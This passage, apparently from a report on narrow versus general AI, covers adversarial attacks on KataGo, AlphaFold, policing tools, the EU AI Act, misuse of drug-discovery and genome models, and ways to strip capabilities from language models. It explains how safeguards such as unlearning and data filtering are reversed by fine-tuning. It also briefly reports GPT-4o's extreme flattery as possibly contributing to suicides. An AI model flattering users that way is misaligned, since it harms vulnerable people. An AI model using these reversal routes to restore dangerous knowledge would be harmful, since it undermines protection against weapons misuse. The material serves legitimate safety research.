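| After the nine-round arms race, against a new adversary | 512 | 81% |

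These figures come from different adversaries, so the rise between May and December 2023 does not mean that KataGo became weaker. The defences made attacks harder, but the new adversary in the last row needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the network it beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that a human player would find similar, so KataGo had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea.

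The vision transformer's failure suggests that the original network design did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions where it is weak. If they are right, the self-play that let AlphaGo Zero learn without human games also left a gap in what such programs learn. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

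These results weaken one practical argument for narrow systems, that developers can test them thoroughly. Go has fixed rules and few possible moves, yet enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 without finding the ring attack, as far as Wang and colleagues know. KataGo's narrowness limited the damage, since it could only lose games. A similar blind spot in a self-driving car or an automated trading system could do far more harm. An action limit would not prevent this, because a system can fail while taking only permitted actions, as KataGo did when it lost by playing legal moves.

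## Why developers still build specialised systems, 2018 to 2026

While DeepMind was making its game programs more general, it was also building systems that each did one scientific job. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. Developers build such systems mostly for practical reasons. A specialised system can outperform anything else at its job, its errors are easier to measure, and in Europe a clearly limited purpose can exempt its developer from some legal duties. But people can still misuse a narrow system, and a few scientific models could do serious harm if misused.

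### AlphaFold and its successors

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which partly determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily. Finding the shape used to require X-ray experiments that could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per protein, as Cleo Abram explains in her 2026 interview with Demis Hassabis for the video series Huge Conversations. Predicting the shape from the order alone had been an open problem for about 50 years.

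In 2018, DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in an international contest for predicting protein structures, and two years later AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino-acid sequence as input and supplements it with similar sequences from other organisms. The similar sequences help because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. AlphaFold 2 outputs positions for the protein's atoms, with a score for how reliable each part of the prediction is likely to be.

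AlphaFold 2 can therefore output only a shape, whether right or wrong. It is even more limited than AlphaGo, which chose a series of moves in order to win, because it makes a prediction and stops. It has no information about what scientists then do with the result. Omohundro's chess robot gained from staying switched on because it could win more games later. AlphaFold 2's training compared predicted shapes with ones that laboratories had already measured, so staying switched on could not make a prediction more accurate.

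AlphaGenome, a later DeepMind system, does a similar job for DNA. It takes a long stretch of genetic sequence and predicts whether a change at one position is likely to cause disease. Hassabis told Abram that it was the best system available for this, but probably not yet good enough to identify which mutation doctors should repair. Diseases that involve several mutations are harder still.

AlphaFold 2's speed changed how biologists could use protein structure prediction. With earlier programs, they would send a sequence to a server and wait days for an answer. In a 2021 meeting, Hassabis worked out on his phone that this was no longer necessary. Biologists knew of about 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold 2 could process one in roughly ten seconds. One machine would have needed about 63 years for all of them, but 64 machines could finish in a year. DeepMind decided to predict every structure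 and put the results in a free database.

Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. According to the University of Cambridge, he said in 2025 that two million researchers were using AlphaFold, and Fortune (2026) put the number at more than three million that February. Its medical benefits are harder to count. Drug development takes about ten years on average, and predicting a protein's structure is only one step in it. Hassabis says only about 10 percent of drugs get through all the clinical stages.

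Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind, is trying to speed this up by linking AlphaFold to other specialised systems. One system proposes a compound. Others predict how strongly it will attach to the target protein and whether it will also attach to any of the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body, which could cause side effects. The software then alters the compound and repeats the predictions. Only the final candidates go to a laboratory for testing.

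This arrangement gives the software more choice than AlphaFold has, because it decides which compound to try next. It can still only propose molecules, which chemists then have to make. AlphaGo had the same kinds of limits, and here too they come from the task. A web browser or an email account, for example, would not have helped AlphaFold predict a protein's shape.

### Hassabis on AlphaFold and chatbots

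In 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory longer and DeepMind would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When Abram read him this remark in 2026, Hassabis described the plan behind it.

Under Hassabis's plan, scientists would have worked on artificial general intelligence together, in an organisation like the physics laboratory CERN, and tried to understand each step before taking the next. He thought this might have taken ten or even twenty years longer. Meanwhile, developers would have built many narrow systems like AlphaFold, each serving "a specific purpose and only that purpose". These could have used algorithms from the research on general intelligence. People would have had new medicines, materials and energy sources without waiting for that research to finish.

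He gave several reasons why events took another course. Language turned out to be much easier for AI than even optimists had expected. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, whose popularity surprised every laboratory, and companies entered what he called a "ferocious commercial pressure race", while the United States and China were also competing. He saw advantages in this course too. Progress is faster, the public can try systems only a few months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers would miss.

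This is closer to a safety argument for narrow AI than anything DeepMind is known to have said about AlphaGo. But Hassabis's plan was cautious about general AI, which he still wanted to build. Narrow systems would have made the delay easier to accept because people would already have been benefiting from AI. He did not say that DeepMind had kept AlphaFold narrow to make it safe. DeepMind had also published Gato, a general agent, about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

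His plan also assumes that developers can build a good narrow system wherever they want one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tested part of this assumption in 2025 by training networks on an artificial task in which some skills depended on simpler ones (summarised in RealKM's *The benefits of narrow AI, and the challenges in its creation*). The networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of examples to learn one narrow skill, because learning the simpler skills helped them learn the harder one. Similarly, a pupil who saw only long-division problems, and never subtraction, would probably learn long division slowly.

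Developers can instead start with a general model and try to extract the skill they need. Michaud and colleagues compared distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a large one's answers, with pruning, which deletes parts of the large network. Pruning tended to work better, but a skill may be spread across many parts of a network, so deleting parts can damage wanted skills and leave unwanted ones behind.

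Most specialised models now come from general ones, usually through further training on a particular task. Companies do this because it is convenient and because one general model can serve many products. A product built this way can look as narrow as AlphaFold even though its underlying model has learned about a very wide range of subjects. When a police force buys such a product, it matters a great deal whether the product deserves the trust that people place in narrow systems.

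### Accuracy and accountability in policing

Police forces were using AI long before chatbots, to compare faces, predict where crimes would happen and estimate whether an offender would reoffend. In a July 2026 preprint, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks of the University of Leeds argue that these tools could be checked because they were narrow.

A developer of a face-matching tool has to define a correct answer before training can start. Two photographs show the same person or they do not. With enough pairs for which the answer is known, the developer can count the tool's mistakes and then count them separately for different groups of people. Suppose a test gives these results:

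| Group | Pairs tested | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| B | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 180 | 1.8% |

The overall rate looks low because most photographs show people from group A. Once developers see the difference, they can look for its cause. If the training data contained few photographs of group B, they can add more or give the existing ones more weight, then repeat the test. They can also change one feature of the input at a time to see which ones affect the answer most. This may show that the tool relies on something irrelevant, such as the background.

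A limited output also makes it easier to assign responsibility. The tool reports how likely a match is, and an officer decides whether to act on it. The officer can consider information the tool lacks, such as an alibi. The developer can document the tool's purpose and error rate. After a wrongful arrest, investigators can then check whether the tool performed worse than documented or the officer used it contrary to its documentation.

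Relins and Birks add that the difficulty of building narrow systems is a reason to favour them. These systems require labelled data and specialist engineers, which keeps their number low enough that regulators and auditors have a realistic chance of examining them. By contrast, a police force can apply a general-purpose model to a new task just by writing a prompt.

Relins and Birks acknowledge that none of this guaranteed good results, and they cite three studies of narrow systems that failed. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs that classified faces as male or female were wrong about up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. That year, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in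 criminal justice. Rashida Richardson and colleagues reported in 2019 that some police departments had developed crime-prediction systems while their records reflected unlawful or biased policing.

The first two studies also support part of the argument, because outsiders could count the errors. The third exposes a weakness in it, because a system can closely match police records and still be wrong about where crime happens if the police have recorded crimes unevenly. A narrow task gives developers something definite to measure, but they may measure the wrong thing. KataGo had a related problem, since years of play against strong opponents had not revealed the ring attack.

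General-purpose models are harder to check because much of their output is free text. Two good summaries of a witness statement may have few sentences in common, so there is no single correct answer to compare them with. A summary can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence is true. Bias may show in word choice, for example if a model describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed".

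Relins and Birks argue that asking an officer to check the summary does little to help, because the officer can find an omission only by reading the original statement, which is the work the software was supposed to save. They conclude that police forces should prefer a narrow tool wherever they have the data and expertise to build one, and should stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers have developed ways of testing them for police work. They accept that a narrow tool will be impractical in many cases.

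They apply this to any product that contains a general-purpose model, however narrow it appears. That seems too strict for some uses. Suppose a police force restricts a language model to sorting emergency calls into five categories. It can test the model on 10,000 calls that experts have already sorted, and calculate error rates as it would for a purpose-built classifier. For measuring accuracy, the limited output and fixed test matter more than how the model was trained.

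Relins and Birks have a stronger case about whether the test results can be relied on. A supplier may replace the model with a new version, which makes the old results unreliable. In the terms used for AlphaGo, the call-sorting system also has an action limit but almost no knowledge limit. The model contains far more knowledge than the task requires, so an unusual call could affect its answer in ways the test did not cover.

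### How European law treats a fixed purpose

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU law of the same name regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Among systems allowed on the market, "high-risk" ones face the strictest rules. A system can count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already requires independent safety checks under certain EU laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. It can also count as high-risk if its use appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit decisions and law enforcement.

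Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses count as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. The whole system then counts as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes it.

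A developer with one clearly described purpose can avoid duties that a developer with vague aims might face, unless that purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. A program that only ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk even though it is about as narrow as commercial software gets.

The Act does exempt some systems whose use is on the list but which do not pose a significant risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four grounds, any one of which is enough:

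- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment.
- It prepares material for a later assessment.

These exemptions are narrow, as an example from recruitment shows. Suppose a company sells software that copies applicants' qualifications from their CVs into a table. The software may qualify for an exemption, since another law firm, Freshfields, gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. If the company adds a second program that uses the table to rank applicants, the two programs together influence a decision about a person, and the exemption no longer applies to the combination. The copying program can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is separable from the ranking program and does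 not contribute to the ranking.

The Commission wants companies to interpret the exemptions narrowly. According to the software company Secure Privacy, a system on the list that profiles people does not qualify for them, and dividing a job among several small models does not change its classification. Keeping the classification the same makes sense for safety, because a chain of narrow systems can make the same decision as one broad system.

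Customers can take on a provider's duties too. If a firm turns a general-purpose system that was not high-risk into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm becomes responsible for the system as though it had built it.

Providers of general-purpose models face separate rules. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These duties would probably not apply to AlphaFold, however much computing power its training took, because it outputs molecular structures, which the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models does not cover.

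The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. The Commission's guidelines are also still a draft and will not be binding even when final. In late 2026, then, a fixed purpose mainly helps companies prepare for future duties.

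An intended purpose is also a weaker limit than any that confined AlphaGo, because it exists only in documents. Two companies could build products on the same language model, one for checking spelling and one for screening job applicants, and the law would treat them differently even if each could do the other's job. Relins and Birks would call both general-purpose because of the model inside. The legal approach makes sense for harms that come from ordinary use, since checking spelling doesn't decide who gets a job, but it protects much less against someone who ignores the instructions.

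### Misuse of scientific models

A narrow system can be dangerous if its one field is dangerous. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an opinion piece in Transformer, argues that a malicious expert seeking to make biological weapons would need only an AI with strong abilities in biology, not one that could do everything a person can. The piece treats loss of control as a risk that does depend on general intelligence, and disputes only the idea that narrow systems pose no other dangers.

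Some of its examples are less convincing. One is GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model whose extreme flattery may have contributed to several suicides. The example shows that a system far short of human ability can do harm, but GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, and a system built for one purpose might never have had such conversations.

Drug-discovery software is a better example. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment with a program their company used to design medicines. Like the system at Isomorphic Labs, the program proposed molecules and scored them, normally giving toxic ones lower scores. After being invited to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, the researchers changed the scoring to favour toxic molecules to see what could happen. Within hours, the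 program had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

The researchers did not make any of these molecules. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and producing a chemical weapon requires ingredients, equipment and skills that the program does not supply. The experiment therefore shows that the software could help with one early step, but it does not show how much closer that would bring anyone to a weapon.

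The program only proposed molecules, so it never exceeded its action limit. But some molecules are dangerous, unlike any arrangement of stones AlphaGo could make on a board. An action limit keeps a system within its field, so it protects people from misuse only if everything in that field is harmless.

Developers of such systems can also try to limit a model's knowledge by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, a model it released in 2025. Evo 2 learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter of a sequence. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and as a result the model performed poorly on them.

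The Arc Institute also published Evo 2's weights, so anyone with enough expertise and computing power could train the model further. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues gave it additional training on viruses that infect people, which restored part of what the developers had left out. The model became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen, but it did only a little better than chance on a harder test of the properties of a virus missing from the additional training.

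Leaving out the data still had some value, because a user then had to obtain the missing sequences and know how to train the model on them. But many viral sequences are public, and the people most capable of misusing a genome model are likely to have the necessary skills. Keeping the weights private would have blocked this route, but it would also have prevented other biologists from adapting the model to their own harmless research.

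## Removing capabilities from language models, 2020 to 2026

The Arc Institute could leave viruses out of Evo 2's training data because genetic databases record which organism each sequence comes from. Developers of language models train on hundreds of millions of documents, mostly web pages that nobody has labeled by subject. If they want a model to lack some piece of knowledge, they have to find the relevant text before training, control where in the network the knowledge ends up, or suppress it after training.

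### Why language models become general

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss:

L = −log p(next token | text so far)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. The formula is the same for a recipe, a legal judgment and a paper on influenza. A model needs some geography to predict how "The capital of Peru is" continues, and some programming to predict the next line of code. Nobody has to choose these subjects, because the text already contains them.

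A language model can learn a capability even from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which quoted French. People could later get the model to produce basic French. GPT-3, which followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, could attempt translation, arithmetic and many other tasks when its prompt included a few examples, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for any of them.

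Rathi and Radford write that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training mostly brings them out in a usable form. While DeepMind needed extra work to get from a program that played Go to one that did other things as well, the developer of a language model has to work to take abilities away.

### Filtering documents before training

The most direct method is to delete unwanted text from the training data, which limits the model's knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep out knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a safer substitute, they used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

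The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from scientific papers. More than 90 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass immediately. A small neural network then estimates whether each remaining document is about the unwanted topics. Filtering all the data this way added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

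The second stage is needed because the blocklist also flags many harmless documents. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it flagged 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but those made up only 44 percent of everything it flagged. O'Brien and colleagues therefore compared a strong filter, which discarded everything the blocklist flagged, with a weaker one, which kept flagged documents that the neural network classified as harmless in the final part of training, where the data contained more science.

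| Training data | Unwanted biology, multiple choice | Unwanted biology, without seeing the options together | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent. The third column shows scores when the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. Filtering lowered these scores to about the level of guessing. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still beat guessing by roughly half as much as the unfiltered model did. Some of that remaining margin may reflect skill at taking tests. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could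 answer from the options alone, but they may have missed some clues of this kind. The strong filter also lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 percentage points, while the weaker filter almost entirely avoided this loss.

Filtering proved hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted topics, while safeguards added after pretraining have typically failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and somebody who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the greater obstacle. Compiling the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous texts should be harder to assemble.

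The filter removes facts from a model but not its ability to read. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when each came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and a model connected to a search engine could find such abstracts itself. This may matter less than it appears to, since a person with the same search engine could read the abstracts too, but a model can still help someone understand a text that would otherwise be too difficult.

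Filtering training data also seems to remove knowledge but not general tendencies. In earlier work by other researchers, models trained without rude and hateful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can be learned from almost any text. If so, developers can filter out knowledge of virology but not a willingness to obey harmful requests.

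They also tried teaching the models false biology. This failed, and in many cases it raised the models' scores on the unwanted topics, possibly because even false documents familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary and style, which helped them guess.

The models in these experiments were weak by the standards of 2025. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they tested only factual knowledge, not whether a model could help with laboratory work. Some leading developers have said that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore have better evidence about filtering in small research models than in the models people use.

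### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document. If a travel article of 1,000 tokens includes 40 about treating a snakebite, discarding it loses 960 harmless tokens, and keeping it lets the model learn from the 40 medical ones. The French in GPT-2's training data likewise came in short passages within English documents.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, again as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. A small neural network marked the medical tokens. It used the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on context. In one version, the model still received the marked tokens as input but was not trained to predict them.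 In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text as badly as a filtered one. It would take less than 1/7,000 of the power used for the largest model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 of that used for a model of the same size trained on filtered documents. Both methods worked better in larger models. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

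On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to guessing, with no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine and a slight one in biology. Their answers to health questions from the public were often nonsense. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. (The paper puts the fall in correct answers at tenfold in its text and up to twentyfold in the caption to its graph.)

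A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline medical questions and answer others, the model trained with placeholders declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more reluctant elsewhere. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think that the placeholder model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. However, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily have such a model refuse questions about infectious disease but discuss neurology.

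These results suggest that token filtering is the better method, and the trend with model size is encouraging. But the largest model tested was roughly a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and medicine is easier to recognise than the virology relevant to weapons. A filter also has to judge text by its subject, but a model may learn a dangerous skill from text on another subject.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

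Every filter makes mistakes, and a model may learn a lot from the few unwanted documents it misses. In 2024, researchers proposed a method that tolerates some of these mistakes. They train the model on the unwanted text but direct what it learns from that text into one part of the network, which they later delete.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is the effect that a small change in the weight would have on the loss. A document on virology normally changes weights all over the network, so its effects become mixed with everything else. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block the gradient along chosen paths, and which paths they block depends on the text. In its simplest form, the change in a weight θ<sub>i</sub> after reading text *x* is

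Δθ<sub>i</sub> = −η × m<sub>i</sub>(x) × ∂L(x)/∂θ<sub>i</sub>

Here η is the step size and m<sub>i</sub>(x) is a mask, either 1 or 0. For virology text, the mask would be 1 in the removable part and 0 elsewhere, so only the removable part would learn from it.

The first test of gradient routing with language models used children's stories and a network of 28 million weights. About a fifth of the stories mentioned trees, forests or woodland, and these were treated as unwanted. The researchers added extra neurons to the network, directed the learning from the unwanted stories into them, deleted them after training, and then trained the network a little more to repair it. When every unwanted story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data gave the most durable result. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse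 at the other stories.

The likely reason is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the removable part has features that help with forest stories, those features also help predict the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network learns less about forests. The researchers saw something similar when they directed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal signals. Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento also became associated with that position.

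A larger test gave weaker results. The researchers used 20 words related to virology to confine the subject to a removable part of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so it initially harmed general ability more. After the researchers repaired the model and briefly tried to teach it virology again, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. A rise of 0.18 means that the model gave the correct next token about 17 percent less probability than before. The deletion was therefore selective, but it did not eliminate the model's knowledge of virology.

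Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by applying the mask directly to the weights, as in the formula above, and by sorting the text into three groups:

| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Clearly about the unwanted subject | Only the removable weights change |
| Clearly about something else | The removable weights count as zero, so the other weights learn to manage without them |
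| Uncertain | All the weights can change |

After training, the developers permanently set the removable weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on the English Wikipedia. To reach a given level of general knowledge, the model needed about 6 percent more computation than usual.

They compared it with two filtered models, one trained without the biology articles and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Then they measured how much biology text each model had to read before it predicted the subject as well as a normal model:

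| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU, explained below) | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Removable weights | 92 million |

The model with removable weights was as durable as the one with the stricter filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It was only 8 percent more durable than a model trained with only biology left out. The method's main advantage is preserving useful knowledge when labels are unreliable.

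In a separate experiment with two languages, less of the unwanted language leaked into the permanent weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If that trend continued, the method would suit large models, but 64 million weights is far too few to tell whether it would. Some overlap between wanted and unwanted knowledge will also remain at any size. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. No choice of mask can delete that shared knowledge without also weakening the model's ordinary biology.

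### Unlearning after training

Filtering and gradient routing both require a developer to train the model from the beginning. Unlearning methods alter a finished model, which is much cheaper. A common one is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with the WMDP questions. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next as the model reads. Its loss has two terms:

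L = ‖h(x<sub>f</sub>) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x<sub>r</sub>) − h₀(x<sub>r</sub>)‖²

In the first term, x<sub>f</sub> is text the model should forget, h gives the activations at one layer, u is a fixed random direction and c is a length. Reducing this term pushes the activations for the unwanted subject towards a meaningless target. The second term penalises any change from the original model's activations, h₀, on text the model should still handle well, x<sub>r</sub>, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

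Suppose an activation has two numbers and the random target is (0, 5). The activation for a virology word starts at (3, 1), so the first term is 3² + 4² = 25. Training moves it to (1, 4), and the term falls to 2. The same change to the weights shifts the activation for an ordinary word from (2, 2) to (2.2, 1.9), a squared distance of 0.05. With α at 100, this adds a penalty of 5. The total still falls from 25 to 7, so training moves the weights this way. If the ordinary word's activation had moved to (2.6, 2), the penalty would have been 36 and the total would have risen to 38.

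Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activations for unwanted text until they are at right angles to the original ones, rather than pushing them towards a random target. Both methods aim to scramble the model's processing of the subject.

Just after unlearning, the RMU model in Rathi and Radford's experiments predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, but it recovered much faster. At 1.8 billion weights, it needed only a thirteenth as much medical text to get back to normal as the model trained with placeholders. Its relative durability declined as the models grew. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking also lost its effect quickly, even when they trained the model further on unrelated text. The same training did not restore knowledge of the unwanted biology in their filtered models. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model for its own harmless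 purposes could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

The loss function suggests why unlearning is easy to reverse. It rewards the model for having the wrong activations when it reads certain text, but it has no term for whether the knowledge is still stored in the weights. A small change that diverts the signal satisfies the loss function as well as a deep one, and further training can easily undo a small change. A test taken immediately after unlearning is therefore weak evidence of how long the effect will last.

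Unlearning methods can still complement filtering. Circuit breaking stopped models from using an abstract that contained the answer, which filtering could not do, and the combination withstood several kinds of attack better than either method alone. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, because developers of closed models can add classifiers or restrict access.

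### Making a narrow model from a general one

All these methods remove one subject and leave a general model. A language-model equivalent of AlphaGo would instead keep one skill and lose the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that a narrow skill may need broad training. Their evidence for this came from a puzzle about strings of ones and zeros.

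In the puzzle, a network receives 64 digits and must output whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd or even, without being given which digits count. An easy version uses four digits, and the hard version combines four easy ones to use 16. Suppose the four groups are 1011, 0110, 0001 and 1111. They contain three, two, one and four ones, so the easy answers are odd, even, odd and even, and the total of ten is even. A network that has computed the easy answers can solve the hard version by checking whether the number of odd groups is odd or even.

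Without the easy answers, the search is enormous. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, and a choice that misses one relevant digit does no better than guessing. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, while none of another 40 trained on the hard puzzle alone did.

Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and do not know how common such dependence is in real tasks. They mention self-driving cars as systems that developers can train without broad text data. Writing software is a more doubtful case, because a programmer has to understand what customers need, and the software may be for anything from hospitals to farms.

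An alternative to training a model narrowly is to train it broadly and then remove what is not needed. In one study, researchers trained a network on two hard puzzles with no digits in common, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first. A little retraining could often restore some skill at the second, because the puzzles relied on overlapping sets of neurons. The amount of overlap varied with the network's random starting values.

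They had more success when they first trained the network with an added penalty:

R = Σ<sub>g</sub> √(Σ<sub>i in g</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²)

Each group *g* contains the weights going into and out of one neuron. The penalty pushes these weights towards zero for neurons that contribute little to the wanted skill. After this, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the model's ability to solve the first puzzle, and they could no longer recover its ability to solve the second.

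They then tried to make a small model for Python programming from Llama 3.2, a general language model with about a billion weights. With the same amount of data, deleting neurons and retraining on Python produced a better model than training a small one from scratch or training it to imitate a larger model. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. The skill was apparently spread so widely that the researchers could not use their measure of relevance to identify a set of Python neurons to keep.

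The experiment did not test what else the small Python models could do. It shows that developers can make a general model smaller while preserving one skill, but it gives no evidence that the other skills disappeared. The smaller model is cheaper to run, but people can't be sure that it has only one skill, as they could with AlphaGo.

Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow models depend on what general ability consists of. If a language model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to copy out the ones they want. If its abilities all come from one general method of reasoning, it may be impossible to make a narrow model as strong as a general one.

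### Language models trained on one subject

Instead of removing capabilities, a few developers train a model on only one subject from the start. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) argues for language models that give up breadth for precision. The term "monotropic" comes from a theory of autism that describes attention concentrated on a few interests. The paper defines a monotropic model as one that is trained mainly or only on one well-defined subject, using data generated by reliable physical or mathematical models. It puts performance on that subject above everything else and is openly incompetent outside it.

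One example is Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million weights that analyses how beams bend under a load using Timoshenko beam theory, a standard engineering theory. Its knowledge is so limited that it cannot discuss poetry or politics.

Leitão Filho and colleagues support their claim of high reliability with two figures, neither of which measures whether the engineering is right. All of the model's answers had a valid structure, and its perplexity was 1.08. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so 1.08 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 93 percent. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, of which 190 are fixed wording that the model predicts with certainty and 10 are the digits of the result. A perplexity of 1.08 would then be consistent with a probability of only 21 percent for each correct digit. An engineer would need to know how far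 the calculated bending is from the true value.

The training data also came from software that solves beam problems. An engineer with that software can get the answer directly, so the language model would have to offer something more, such as accepting questions in ordinary language.

The broader argument is that a model specialised in one field outperforms a general model of the same size in that field. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes fields are largely independent. The puzzle with 64 digits violates that assumption, since networks trained only on the hard version never learned it. The argument probably holds for beams, where one theory covers everything the model has to do. It is much less convincing for law or medicine, where a useful system has to understand people's descriptions of their lives.

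Incompetence outside its field does not automatically make a model safe either. A model trained only on texts about beams still answers questions about a bridge's foundations, and its answers may look like proper calculations. According to the paper, a model needs additional mechanisms to recognise and decline such questions, and researchers are still working on these.

### Narrow training with broad effects

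Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a specialised one, removes little of what the model learned in earlier training. It can also change the model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the fine-tuning examples.

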